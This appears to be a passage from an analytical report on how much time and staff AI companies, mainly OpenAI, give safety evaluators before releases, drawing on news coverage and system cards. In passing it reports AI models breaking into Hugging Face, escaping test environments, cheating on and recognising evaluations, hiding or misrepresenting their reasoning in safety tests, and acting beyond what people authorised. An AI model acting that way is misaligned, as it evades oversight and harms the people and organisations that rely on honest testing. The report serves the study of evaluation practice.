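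Alarming results are more likely than reassuring ones to be checked again. A score above a threshold can delay a release or force the company to add safeguards, so somebody will probably ask whether it is right. Fewer people have a reason to question a low score, because it lets the launch go ahead. Cohen and colleagues give a similar explanation for why hurried drug regulators approve more drugs instead of rejecting more. Companies and patients object to a rejection at once, whereas the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. If AI companies behave the same way, they will correct more of the errors that exaggerate a danger than of those that hide one.

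A tester with too little time can at least decline to offer reassurance, as Apollo Research did with Astra. But a table of completed checks would still list Apollo's evaluation as done.

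## How much time evaluators get before a release

Apollo is one of several evaluators that have run short of time. Since 2024, people who test OpenAI's models have repeatedly said they had a week or less to do so. Journalists usually compare this with the six months of testing that testers remember for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

### From six months to under a week

The six-month figure comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report, retold in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. It is therefore a recollection from two years after GPT-4's release. TechBriefly (2025) adds that the testers discovered GPT-4's concerning capabilities only after two months. If so, a one-week test might well have missed them. But the testers had few earlier models to learn from, and they probably spent some of those two months working out what to look for.

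When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it had a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. The Washington Post reported that July that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety testing into a single week. Its account relies on three people who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. They said that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the new tests to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, which suggests that the leaders did not expect the tests to change their plans.

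The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* quotes an anonymous source as saying, "We basically failed at the process." Lindsey Held, a spokeswoman for OpenAI, said the company had not cut corners, though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The most useful account comes from an unnamed representative of the preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risk. This person said the team had done all the tests, but on a compressed schedule, and was now rethinking its approach. The representative was defending the tests, and so had little reason to invent the time pressure. If so, the team skipped no tests, and any loss was in their depth or in the time left to consider the results. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* notes that the work required human evaluators, who are harder to speed up than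 automated tests.

METR's testing periods are the best sourced, because METR describes its own work under its own name. It received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. In April it reported on two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it worked "in a relatively short time" and tried only simple scaffolds. METR expected that more elicitation could produce higher scores. METR depends on OpenAI for access, so it has more reason to play down how short its testing time was than to exaggerate it.

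The Financial Times published its report on 11 April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who said that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" for evaluations and that the tests had become less thorough, with fewer resources. TechBriefly puts the time for o3 at under a week. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* quotes one of the model's testers, who called the pace reckless and thought OpenAI was hurrying because demand was high. These people spoke before the release, so the schedule they described could still have changed.

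City AM also reports that some researchers inside OpenAI thought it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes a narrower complaint, that OpenAI had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models for misuse but had reportedly done so only with older, less capable models. Such testing takes custom datasets and outside experts. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, raised the same concern under his own name and said the public deserved to know if the company was not keeping its commitment. This narrower complaint is better supported, and it is the closest any of these accounts comes to identifying a missing test.

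OpenAI defended its short testing period by saying that automation had made testing more efficient and that it still evaluated its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. A former employee had called it bad practice to release a different model from the one tested, and OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions. It also said that no standard required the extra training Adler had in mind, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". In the accounts by The Decoder and Outsource Accelerator, OpenAI does not give a different number of days for o3 or claim that the testing period was long.

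### Accounts from 2026

Testers complained about short evaluation periods again in July 2026, soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, telling Axios that they now had days instead of weeks. Axios does not say how many testers it spoke to or whose models they were testing. Chan, the former METR researcher, also told Axios that models now cheat more and increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them. Evaluators therefore need longer to work out what a score means, so a period that was long enough in 2024 could be too short today even if nobody had cut it.

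New York Times reporters saw internal OpenAI messages in September, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries an extract from their story. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees emailed top executives with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

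Because reporters saw the messages, this is better evidence of launch pressure than someone's memory of a conversation. However, the employees asked OpenAI to supervise its tests more closely, and the executives wanted those tests to go ahead. The release schedule apparently outweighed a safety concern, but the exchange does not show that OpenAI shortened or dropped an evaluation. It is also unclear whether closer monitoring would have prevented the attack.

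David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, where he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. After resigning, he published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to CNA, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the level of care he believes it needs.

If those 12 launches were spread evenly over his time there, OpenAI launched a model every three and a half months. At that rate, a team that spent six months on each model would usually have two in testing at once. To test every model for as long as GPT-4, OpenAI would have to add evaluators, release fewer models or do less work on each model per month.

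Robinson's main concern was the company's culture. Mint quotes him criticising an "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He wants AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, and he wants new science to make sure that more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching. Longer testing periods alone would not achieve either. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he felt he should have stayed and fought for change, but found this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It said it was also working more with external evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

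In late November, Axios published a report on unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* says the report drew on more than 20 interviews with people who knew about the companies' internal discussions. They described a split between researchers and executives over how fast to develop AI. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that some of the models hid how they reached their answers during safety tests or gave misleading explanations. The coverage doesn't mention how long testing lasted, but it suggests that the argument has shifted since 2025, when testers mostly wanted more days. Some researchers now worry that a model can look safe in a test and act differently elsewhere. Extra days would help with this only if evaluators had a method that could use them.

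### Comparing the periods

| Model | Reported time | Who had it | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | six months | people who tested the model | unnamed sources, two years later |
| GPT-4o (2024) | one week | OpenAI's safety team | unnamed sources; a team representative confirmed that the schedule was compressed |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | one week between access and release | METR | METR |
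| o3 (2025) | under a week | staff and outside groups | unnamed sources |
| o3 and o4-mini (2025) | "a relatively short time" | METR | METR |
| Unnamed models (2026) | days instead of weeks | some testers | unnamed testers |

The reported periods fall sharply between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then stay at about a week. The evidence for a long decline therefore depends heavily on GPT-4, the oldest case, which testers described from memory. The account testers gave Axios in 2026 does not quite match this pattern, because they had apparently been given weeks at some point after GPT-4o's one-week test. They may work for a different organisation or test another company's models. Every model named in the table is OpenAI's, so the figures do not cover how long Anthropic or Google DeepMind give evaluators.

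The periods also measure different things. GPT-4o's week was for the company's own tests, while GPT-4.5's was the time between METR's first access and the release. OpenAI's staff can start on a model long before an outsider sees it, so METR's week with GPT-4.5 does not show how long OpenAI spent testing the model. In a November 2025 account of its external testing, OpenAI says that outside evaluations supplement those it runs under its safety framework. OpenAI also gives external evaluators some of its own results, which can save them time by showing where a model has improved. The figure for o3 is harder to explain by the difference between internal and external testing, because the eight people included staff in their complaint.

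Evaluators can also reuse tests from an earlier model. A team that spends four months designing tests and two months running them needs only two months the next time, provided the tests are still hard enough. Reuse could explain part of the drop in testing time after GPT-4, but it explains less of GPT-4o's short week, because the team was using a new set of tests. It also does little to address the concern of testers who found GPT-4's concerning capabilities after two months. Reused tests cover dangers someone has already thought of, and a more capable model may have others.

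OpenAI's point about automation is reasonable for some of the work. The team of ten in the earlier example needed four weeks, or 1,200 hours, to complete its plan. In one week it would have only 300 hours, so automation would have to save the other 900, or three quarters of the work, for the team to finish the same plan to the same standard. That may be possible for coding tests that a computer scores, but it seems much less likely for tests that need custom datasets and outside experts, like the ones Adler had in mind. OpenAI could instead put 40 people on the work for a week, but they would have less time to use what they learn from early tests in later ones.

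People who are unhappy with their schedule have more reason to call a journalist than those who had enough time, so unnamed sources are not a random sample of testers. The Financial Times described its eight sources as familiar with the matter, so some may not have tested a model themselves. Repeated coverage can also make the evidence look broader than it is. Most articles about the testing of o3 retell the same report, so together they count as one source.

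Still, the agreement among these accounts is hard to attribute to a few unhappy employees. METR described its limited time publicly, and a representative of OpenAI's own preparedness team acknowledged the compressed schedule for GPT-4o. Together with the Financial Times report, these statements make it likely that some evaluations of OpenAI's models in 2024 and 2025 lasted about a week or less, but they do not establish a typical testing period for OpenAI or the industry. City AM quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who pointed out that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do. Without such a requirement, outsiders learn about testing periods mainly from people who choose to talk.

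### A short deadline is not a staff move

None of these accounts describes a manager moving an evaluator to other work. GPT-4o's safety team felt pressure to finish its tests before the launch, which suggests that the launch instead kept its members working on evaluation. The executives in the New York Times story also wanted the tests done quickly. Both cases fit the earlier point that evaluations a company must finish before a release can become urgent launch work.

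The "fewer resources" claim in the Financial Times report is the closest to evidence that OpenAI moved staff from testing to launches. But "resources" could mean people, computing power, money or access to outside experts. Even if OpenAI did have fewer people testing its models, the missing testers might have left the company or changed roles long before the launch.

A short deadline can hide a staff move. Suppose two evaluators spend a month helping with a product launch, so testing of the next model starts three weeks late. The remaining testers would see only that they had one week instead of four, and they would probably blame the release date when they spoke to a journalist. Reports of short testing therefore neither prove that companies move evaluators nor rule it out.

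When a company brings a release forward, an external evaluator with a week's access loses time, whether or not the company also reassigns its own staff. More external testing could also leave internal evaluators less time for their own tests, if the company asks them to answer the outsiders' technical questions.

### When the release date moves

Companies sometimes delay one feature of a release to give its testers more time, rather than rush the tests or hold up the whole launch. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on time but delayed its voice feature to the autumn because safety tests were still under way.

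On 7 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused any internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. Later that month it said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the 7 August pause. Outsiders do not know when OpenAI originally planned to release the model, so they cannot tell whether the pauses delayed it or gave evaluators more time.

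The delay to OpenAI's next model was clearer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what people had authorised it to do. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI discussed the decision in a document of 18 November and said it had wanted more time to meet its safety criteria. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers who had expected a new Astra model in October waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer.

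Staff have had to wait for some models too. OpenAI says that after testing a new system, it restored limited internal access to models built for long tasks, which implies that staff had earlier lost some or all of their access.

Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic told Axios it had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to strengthen security. Anthropic also said it might hold back a model even at a commercial cost. The delay is stronger evidence of the company's willingness to wait than that statement, but it was made for security reasons and came before there was a finished model to test.

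These cases show that AI companies do not always put the schedule first. Several date from after the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI may have become more cautious since the testers complained in 2024 and 2025. In October, Robinson still thought OpenAI was not careful enough, although it had already shelved GPT-6.1.

OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 because its tests had found a problem. A company might not delay a release when a test is merely unfinished. This difference matters for coverage because executives can respond to a definite bad result, but have to guess what a missing result would have shown. GPT-4o's voice feature is a better example of a company waiting for tests to finish.

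The public record probably misses many small delays. If a company moves an unannounced release back by a week so that its biology specialists can finish testing, it has no reason to tell anyone, and its testers have little to complain about. Journalists are more likely to hear about rushed tests and major cancellations than about ordinary schedules that worked, so news reports cannot show how often companies delay a release instead of rushing the tests.

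Safety precautions can also interrupt testing. Exame reports that Anthropic tightened its rules for evaluations in the autumn of 2026 and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models access to the internet. This was a sensible precaution after models had escaped from test environments. But if the release date had stayed the same, evaluators would have had less time to finish the suspended tests.

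## Reassignments and departures in AI evaluation teams

Reports of short testing don't show whether companies moved their evaluators. The known staff changes include temporary moves to urgent work, lasting reorganisations, and departures. Most of the people journalists name are leaders, such as a head of safety who resigns, and an engineer who spends three weeks repairing a product goes unreported.

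### Moves to urgent work

The best-known request for temporary transfers at an AI company is Sam Altman's "code red" memo of December 2025, which asked OpenAI's staff to put ChatGPT first. Altman encouraged the transfers and planned a daily call with the people responsible for the work, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by NDTV. He wanted to let users customise ChatGPT more, and to improve the model's behaviour and the company's image generation.

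This diverted staff, but the stated purpose was to improve an existing product, and there was no launch date. OpenAI was also developing a new model, code-named Garlic, so an approaching launch may have added to the urgency.

The projects reportedly set back were not safety evaluations. They included the work on agents and advertising that Bloomberg mentions. Dataconomy also reports that the teams behind the video generator Sora and the image model DALL-E had limited resources, and that OpenAI had wound down several projects unrelated to language. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the Financial Times that the company remained committed to long-term foundational research.

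None of these accounts mentions an evaluator among the staff who moved. This is only weak evidence that no evaluators moved, because the press rarely reports such small moves. Altman wanted better model behaviour, which gives some reason to suspect that evaluators did move, since people who test how a model misbehaves would be useful for that work. But delaying the agents would also have delayed the need to test them, so a few evaluators could have moved to ChatGPT without leaving any check unfinished at its deadline.

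Staff can also move in the opposite direction. Anthropic wrote in an August 2026 post that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This shows that a large AI company can take many people off its products when its leaders decide that other work is more urgent.

It probably added few hours of evaluation work directly, because security, reliability and privacy work is different from testing a model for dangerous abilities. The indirect benefit could be larger, because engineers who make test environments more secure could help evaluators resume tests that a company has suspended for fear a model might escape.

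### The Preparedness team at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness team had the job of finding out whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designing ways to prevent one. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, dates the team to December 2023. OpenAI's safety framework defined the team's responsibilities and at first covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

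Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, led the team until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning without announcing it publicly. The move came days before a group of US senators wrote to Altman about safety. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over as head, and Tejal Patwardhan began managing the team day to day. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

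Obsolete does not attribute Mądry's move to a launch. The move also cannot explain why OpenAI reportedly spent only a week testing GPT-4o, because that was two months earlier, when Mądry was still in charge. But if he really was the only safety leader with much influence, the team would have found it harder to resist the next tight deadline without him.

Candela held the post for about eight months. In April 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" on an OpenAI healthcare team three weeks earlier, after 11 years without writing code for a project. He presented the move as one he had wanted. OpenAI said he had been closely involved in preparing the new version of its safety framework and would probably still contribute to preparedness "in some capacity".

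He changed roles a few weeks before OpenAI released o3, whose testers complained that they had only days to test it. A head of department runs few tests personally, so his move probably removed few evaluator-hours. But the head would also be the one to ask executives for more time, which may be harder for someone who has just taken over. A change of leader could plausibly shorten testing in this way, but the dates alone do not show that it happened with o3.

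An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had placed all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal had led for two months. By then, the Preparedness team's work was spread across several teams that dealt with capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. So when reports of a break-up appeared in 2026, at least part of the work had been outside a single team for more than a year.

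The next known head, Dylan Scandinaro, arrived from Anthropic in February 2026, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. He led the team for about six months, barely longer than the 24 weeks it took to replace one biology specialist in the earlier example.

Johannes Heidecke became OpenAI's head of safety systems in 2024, and his work covered the alignment of models as well as preparedness evaluations. On 10 July 2026, Wired reported that he was leaving after OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain would be interim head of safety systems. Chen told staff that the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models,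 products and launches.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at about the same time, judging by the dates in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), so Heidecke's departure probably came too late to affect that model's tests much. An effect is more likely to show up in the tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

### Did OpenAI disband the team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Constantin first repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) without asking OpenAI for comment. The next day she added a reply from a company spokesperson, who said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders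 for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

Despite the denial, each domain has its own leader in both accounts, and the dispute is over whether these people still form a team. Both accounts could be partly right if OpenAI kept the name for a group whose members now sat in different departments. Scandinaro's move partly supports the newspaper's version. Adnkronos reports that he stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, so the team had at least lost its leader.

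The accounts also differ on whether anyone lost a job. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* refers to "staff cuts", while Constantin writes that nobody appears to have been dismissed. Constantin's version fits better with the Financial Times' own account, in which senior employees took on the work within other teams. If Constantin is right, OpenAI kept most of the expertise, and any evaluator-hours lost were due to the disruption or to the staff's new duties.

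According to Engadget, OpenAI called the change "streamlining" ahead of its planned stock market listing, after Altman asked staff to drop "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT. Calcalist quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that technological advances required "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring safety and security closer to model development. Neither Altman nor Brockman named a particular launch.

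OpenAI released Astra about five weeks after the reported break-up, so people with new managers had to test the company's most capable model. Handovers take time, and the Hugging Face attack had already happened in July. Yet OpenAI published Astra's results in all three areas its spokesperson had listed, and it added the new blocking evaluations. The work clearly continued, but the reorganisation could still have made some tests less thorough or led managers to drop others.

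Staffing figures would help settle this, but ETV Bharat and The Next Web name the leaders without saying how many evaluators worked for them. They also don't report the evaluators' hours before and during a launch.

### One central team or several

The main argument for spreading specialists across teams is that they learn about a model sooner. A biologist working beside the people training it can start testing an early checkpoint and may persuade them to change course while that is still easy. Chen reasoned similarly. A central team that first sees a finished model can do little except approve it or ask for a delay.

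Critics of the merger argue, according to The Next Web's summary, that a safety team inside the research organisation is less independent and has less leverage to delay or block a product. Placing the team there also makes it easier to divert its staff to launches. If a biology evaluator reports to a manager who is responsible for a launch, that manager can ask for two weeks' help without negotiating with anyone, and there may be no record of a transfer. If the evaluator belonged to a separate team, the manager would have to ask that team's head, who could refuse.

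A central team can also share out work that several people are able to do, such as repairing test software. The queueing model from earlier gives an idea of the benefit. Suppose one team uses 85 per cent of its capacity and takes two working days on average to complete a request. The mean wait before it starts on a request is

0.85 ÷ 0.15 × 2 = about 11 working days

If the team splits into three, each with a third of the requests and capacity, each new team is still 85 per cent busy but takes six days to complete a request, so the mean wait triples to 34 working days. The wait grows because one team can have a queue while another has nothing to do. Pooling staff doesn't shorten the wait for work that only a specialist can do.

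Constantin objects that under the new arrangement, no single team "now holds the whole picture". This matters most for dangers that cross domains. The models that attacked Hugging Face used hacking skills and acted outside their instructions during a test, so the problem belonged partly to cybersecurity and partly to alignment. Separate teams might each assume that the other had a test for it.

A central team does not guarantee an overall view, however. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures had been "very siloed" and that they could never tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. The Preparedness team existed during at least part of the period former staff described. Relying on one team also makes its leader harder to replace, as the comment about Mądry suggests.

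The number of teams probably matters less than who can see the whole evaluation plan and refuse to let its staff be reassigned. At OpenAI that person now seems to be Jain, if the spokesperson's description is accurate. She reports to Glaese, who is also responsible for research, so her ability to refuse depends on how Glaese weighs safety against research.

### People who left OpenAI

OpenAI has lost many safety leaders, but a departure does not necessarily reduce testing. Fortune (2024) described an exodus of researchers working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of work. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk".

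By then OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team, which researched how to safely build AI smarter than humans. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He and David Robinson, who later complained about the pace of launches, came closest to giving launches as a reason for leaving, although both were complaining about the company's priorities in general. OpenAI had promised Superalignment 20 per cent of its computing power, but the team never received that much, according to a Fortune report cited by Obsolete. The shortage would have slowed the team's research even if every member had stayed.

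OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned and other departments absorbed its work. He cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. OpenAI closed its mission alignment team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI had created that team to promote its aim of making AGI benefit everyone.

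Only Preparedness had the specific job of assessing models for catastrophic risks, although lists of disbanded safety teams usually include it alongside these three. Closing the other three may have weakened research or made dissent less likely, but it would have reduced coverage only if their members also ran checks in the evaluation plan or evaluators had to take over their work.

More leaders left in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Agarwal, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar and Joshua Achiam, who had led mission alignment. Agarwal's July departure is the most relevant to evaluation apart from Heidecke's. In 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that she was in charge of deciding which safeguards a model needed, based on evaluations. Leadership of the Safety Advisory Group rotates every year, so she may have handed over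 that job before she left.

The reasons for these exits probably varied. Axios reports that the company was changing its leadership before its stock market listing, and one Axios source called the wider wave of departures an overdue clearing-out of underperformers. Sales and operations executives left in the same weeks, which suggests that safety was not the only target. Axios also cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were undergoing a messy reorganisation. This may have affected more evaluators than any one executive's departure, since a reorganisation can change the duties of everyone in a team.

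### Former employees' claims about xAI

Former employees of Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, say there was hardly any safety work to interrupt. One told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at the company, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. A second said there was "zero safety whatsoever" in the image model or the chatbot, and claimed that Musk was deliberately making the model less restrained because he regarded safety measures as censorship.

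These interviews came as xAI was losing senior staff. Fortune (2026) reported in February that two of xAI's founders and at least six other researchers had left within a few weeks. One of the founders, Jimmy Ba, had led both research and safety. His farewell post, in which he thanked Musk and said he would remain a friend of the team, does not suggest that he left over safety.

Musk described some of the departures as part of a restructuring. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes him saying the company had to "part with some people" to "improve speed of execution". Of the explanations companies have given for these staff changes, this comes closest to citing launch pressure. But Musk did not name a launch or say that the people who left had been evaluators, and a company can want to move faster for other reasons.

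Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports on a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former engineer who says he repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was failing to prioritise safety. He says the company fired him in September 2025, before a planned presentation to its leaders on the subject. He now runs an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). A court would have to test his allegations, and he has an interest in winning.

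The claims still support one another somewhat, because Kim complained months before The Verge's interviews. Grok had also generated sexualised images of children. A company that tested its safeguards poorly would be likely to have such a failure, but it could also happen if staff found the problem and executives ignored it.

If the former employees are right, xAI planned too few checks, rather than losing coverage because staff were moved to other work. Returning every reassigned engineer to their old job would not help much, because those jobs would not have included the missing tests. The second employee's claim about Musk also suggests a decision at the top of the company more than a shortage of staff.

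### Turnover at the American testing centre

When a developer has too few evaluators, a government institute can do some of the testing if it has enough staff. The American institute, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days of being hired. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has since been acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

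The centre has lost other staff too. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In June, Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reported that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, had "gutted" American security teams. These teams do much more than test AI models, so "gutted" doesn't indicate how many evaluators the government lost.

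President Trump had just signed an order to expand voluntary government testing of frontier models, so the government was planning more tests while its testing centre was short of leaders and, probably, experienced staff. These departures could affect coverage in much the same way as reassignments to an urgent launch, although no company's launch caused them. A developer that relies on the centre for a particular test may find out shortly before a release that nobody there can run it.

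Outsiders can't easily tell how much testing the centre still does, because it has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The centre may have continued to test models but shared the results only privately. ABC News reports that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress unwelcome findings, while others hope the connection will bring the centre more money.

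## Whether the evaluations that companies report have been reduced

If companies test less when they lose evaluators, the reduction should eventually show in what they publish. Outsiders don't have the original evaluation plans, so they have to compare system cards with the promises in a company's safety framework or the tests listed in an earlier model's card.

### What companies promise to test

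Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and a company can do more than it promises in writing. But a company that matched the best of its peers on each criterion would score 54 per cent, so the strictness of the criteria does not fully explain the low scores.

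They found that many commitments are too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. A company that promised to evaluate its models "as appropriate" could probably run fewer evaluations without breaking its promise.

Under the rules Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4.1, an outsider who knew the dates could check whether the six-month trigger for new evaluations had passed. Without a fixed interval or trigger, no evaluation is ever overdue, and coverage can't be calculated because there is no number of due evaluations to compare the completed ones against.

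A firm schedule also makes small failures visible, because a company without one has no delay to report. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and acknowledged that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. It had used the extra days to improve the tests, and it judged the added risk minimal. It also thought that standard elicitation techniques might have drawn slightly better performance from the model in some tests, which is a shortfall in the depth of testing.

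Companies also rewrite their commitments, and Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened without clear justification. They point out that outsiders need change logs to tell a sensible revision from a lower standard. California's law SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, but what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law may give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

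### Three OpenAI system cards

An earlier model's card is a better substitute for the plan because it names individual tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates from August 2025. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2, which the company released on 11 December, ten days after the "code red" memo. The release appears to have been part of the same push, judging by a Reuters headline listed in the encyclopedia article *GPT 5.2*. GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026.

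| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-risk domains | biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | the same three | the same three |
| OpenAI's own biology tests | 5 | 4 | 8, plus 2 it was retiring |
| External evaluators | METR, SecureBio, Pattern Labs, Apollo, Gray Swan, Microsoft and others | Irregular, Apollo | UK AISI, SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo and Gray Swan, among others |
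| Carried over | most safety results for the Pro setting, from the standard model | biology classification and safeguards, from GPT-5 | earlier laboratory uplift studies |
| Dropped, with a reason | cyber exercises with the solution supplied (too easy) | standard disallowed-content test (saturated); school and college hacking challenges (models have improved) | two prompt-injection tests (saturated); two biology design tests (better replacements) |
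| Absent, without a reason | starting point of the comparison | long-form biology questions, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, sycophancy, instruction hierarchy | none in biology |

If GPT-5's 13 tests in the three severe-risk domains had been the plan for GPT-5.2, OpenAI would have completed 10 of them, or 77 per cent. These were four of the five tests in biology, both in cybersecurity and four of the six in AI self-improvement. OpenAI also added a cybersecurity test, CVE-Bench, which should be counted separately.

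But an update may need fewer tests than a new model, and GPT-5's list of evaluations was not the plan for GPT-5.2. OpenAI already treated the GPT-5 series as High capability in biology, so another high score would not have changed the classification. In cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, OpenAI found GPT-5.2 about as capable as the existing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

OpenAI would probably have learned little from some of the missing tests. The long-form biology questions covered five stages of creating a biological threat, and a helpful-only version of GPT-5 already seemed able to bring together information on all five. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Lancer both measure software engineering, which other tests in the GPT-5.2 card also cover. OpenAI did not give these reasons for leaving the tests out, but they are plausible.

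The GPT-5.2 card's omission of the instruction hierarchy test is harder to dismiss. The test measures whether a model follows its developer's rules when a user tries to override them. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's faster version had got worse at this and said it would follow up with a fix. The GPT-5.2 card has no result for the test, so readers cannot tell from it whether the fix worked. Astra's later card covers instruction hierarchy again, but with a newer test, on which the model scored 99.99 per cent.

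OpenAI also stopped reporting its standard test of disallowed content, on which its models scored almost perfectly. It had said in the GPT-5 card, four months before the "code red", that it planned to do this soon, so a staff move in December cannot have been the original reason. OpenAI gave no such notice for the five tests that are missing without explanation.

The drop in reported external testing is larger. For GPT-5, OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers and experts. METR spent three weeks testing how the model might act autonomously. The GPT-5.2 card gives no total for external work and names no external evaluator for biology or AI self-improvement. OpenAI used virology questions from SecureBio but ran them itself.

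This change did not last. The contents list of the system card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, names four external evaluators: Irregular, Apollo, and the British and American government institutes. OpenAI may have cut external testing for GPT-5.2 because it was in a hurry, then added more for a larger upgrade. It may equally have been following a rule that smaller updates need fewer external evaluators.

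The tests for AI self-improvement changed so quickly that their number is weak evidence of a trend. The GPT-5 system card reported six, the GPT-5.2 card reported four of those six, and the GPT-5.5 card reported four, only two of which were in both earlier cards.

### Whether OpenAI tested less thoroughly

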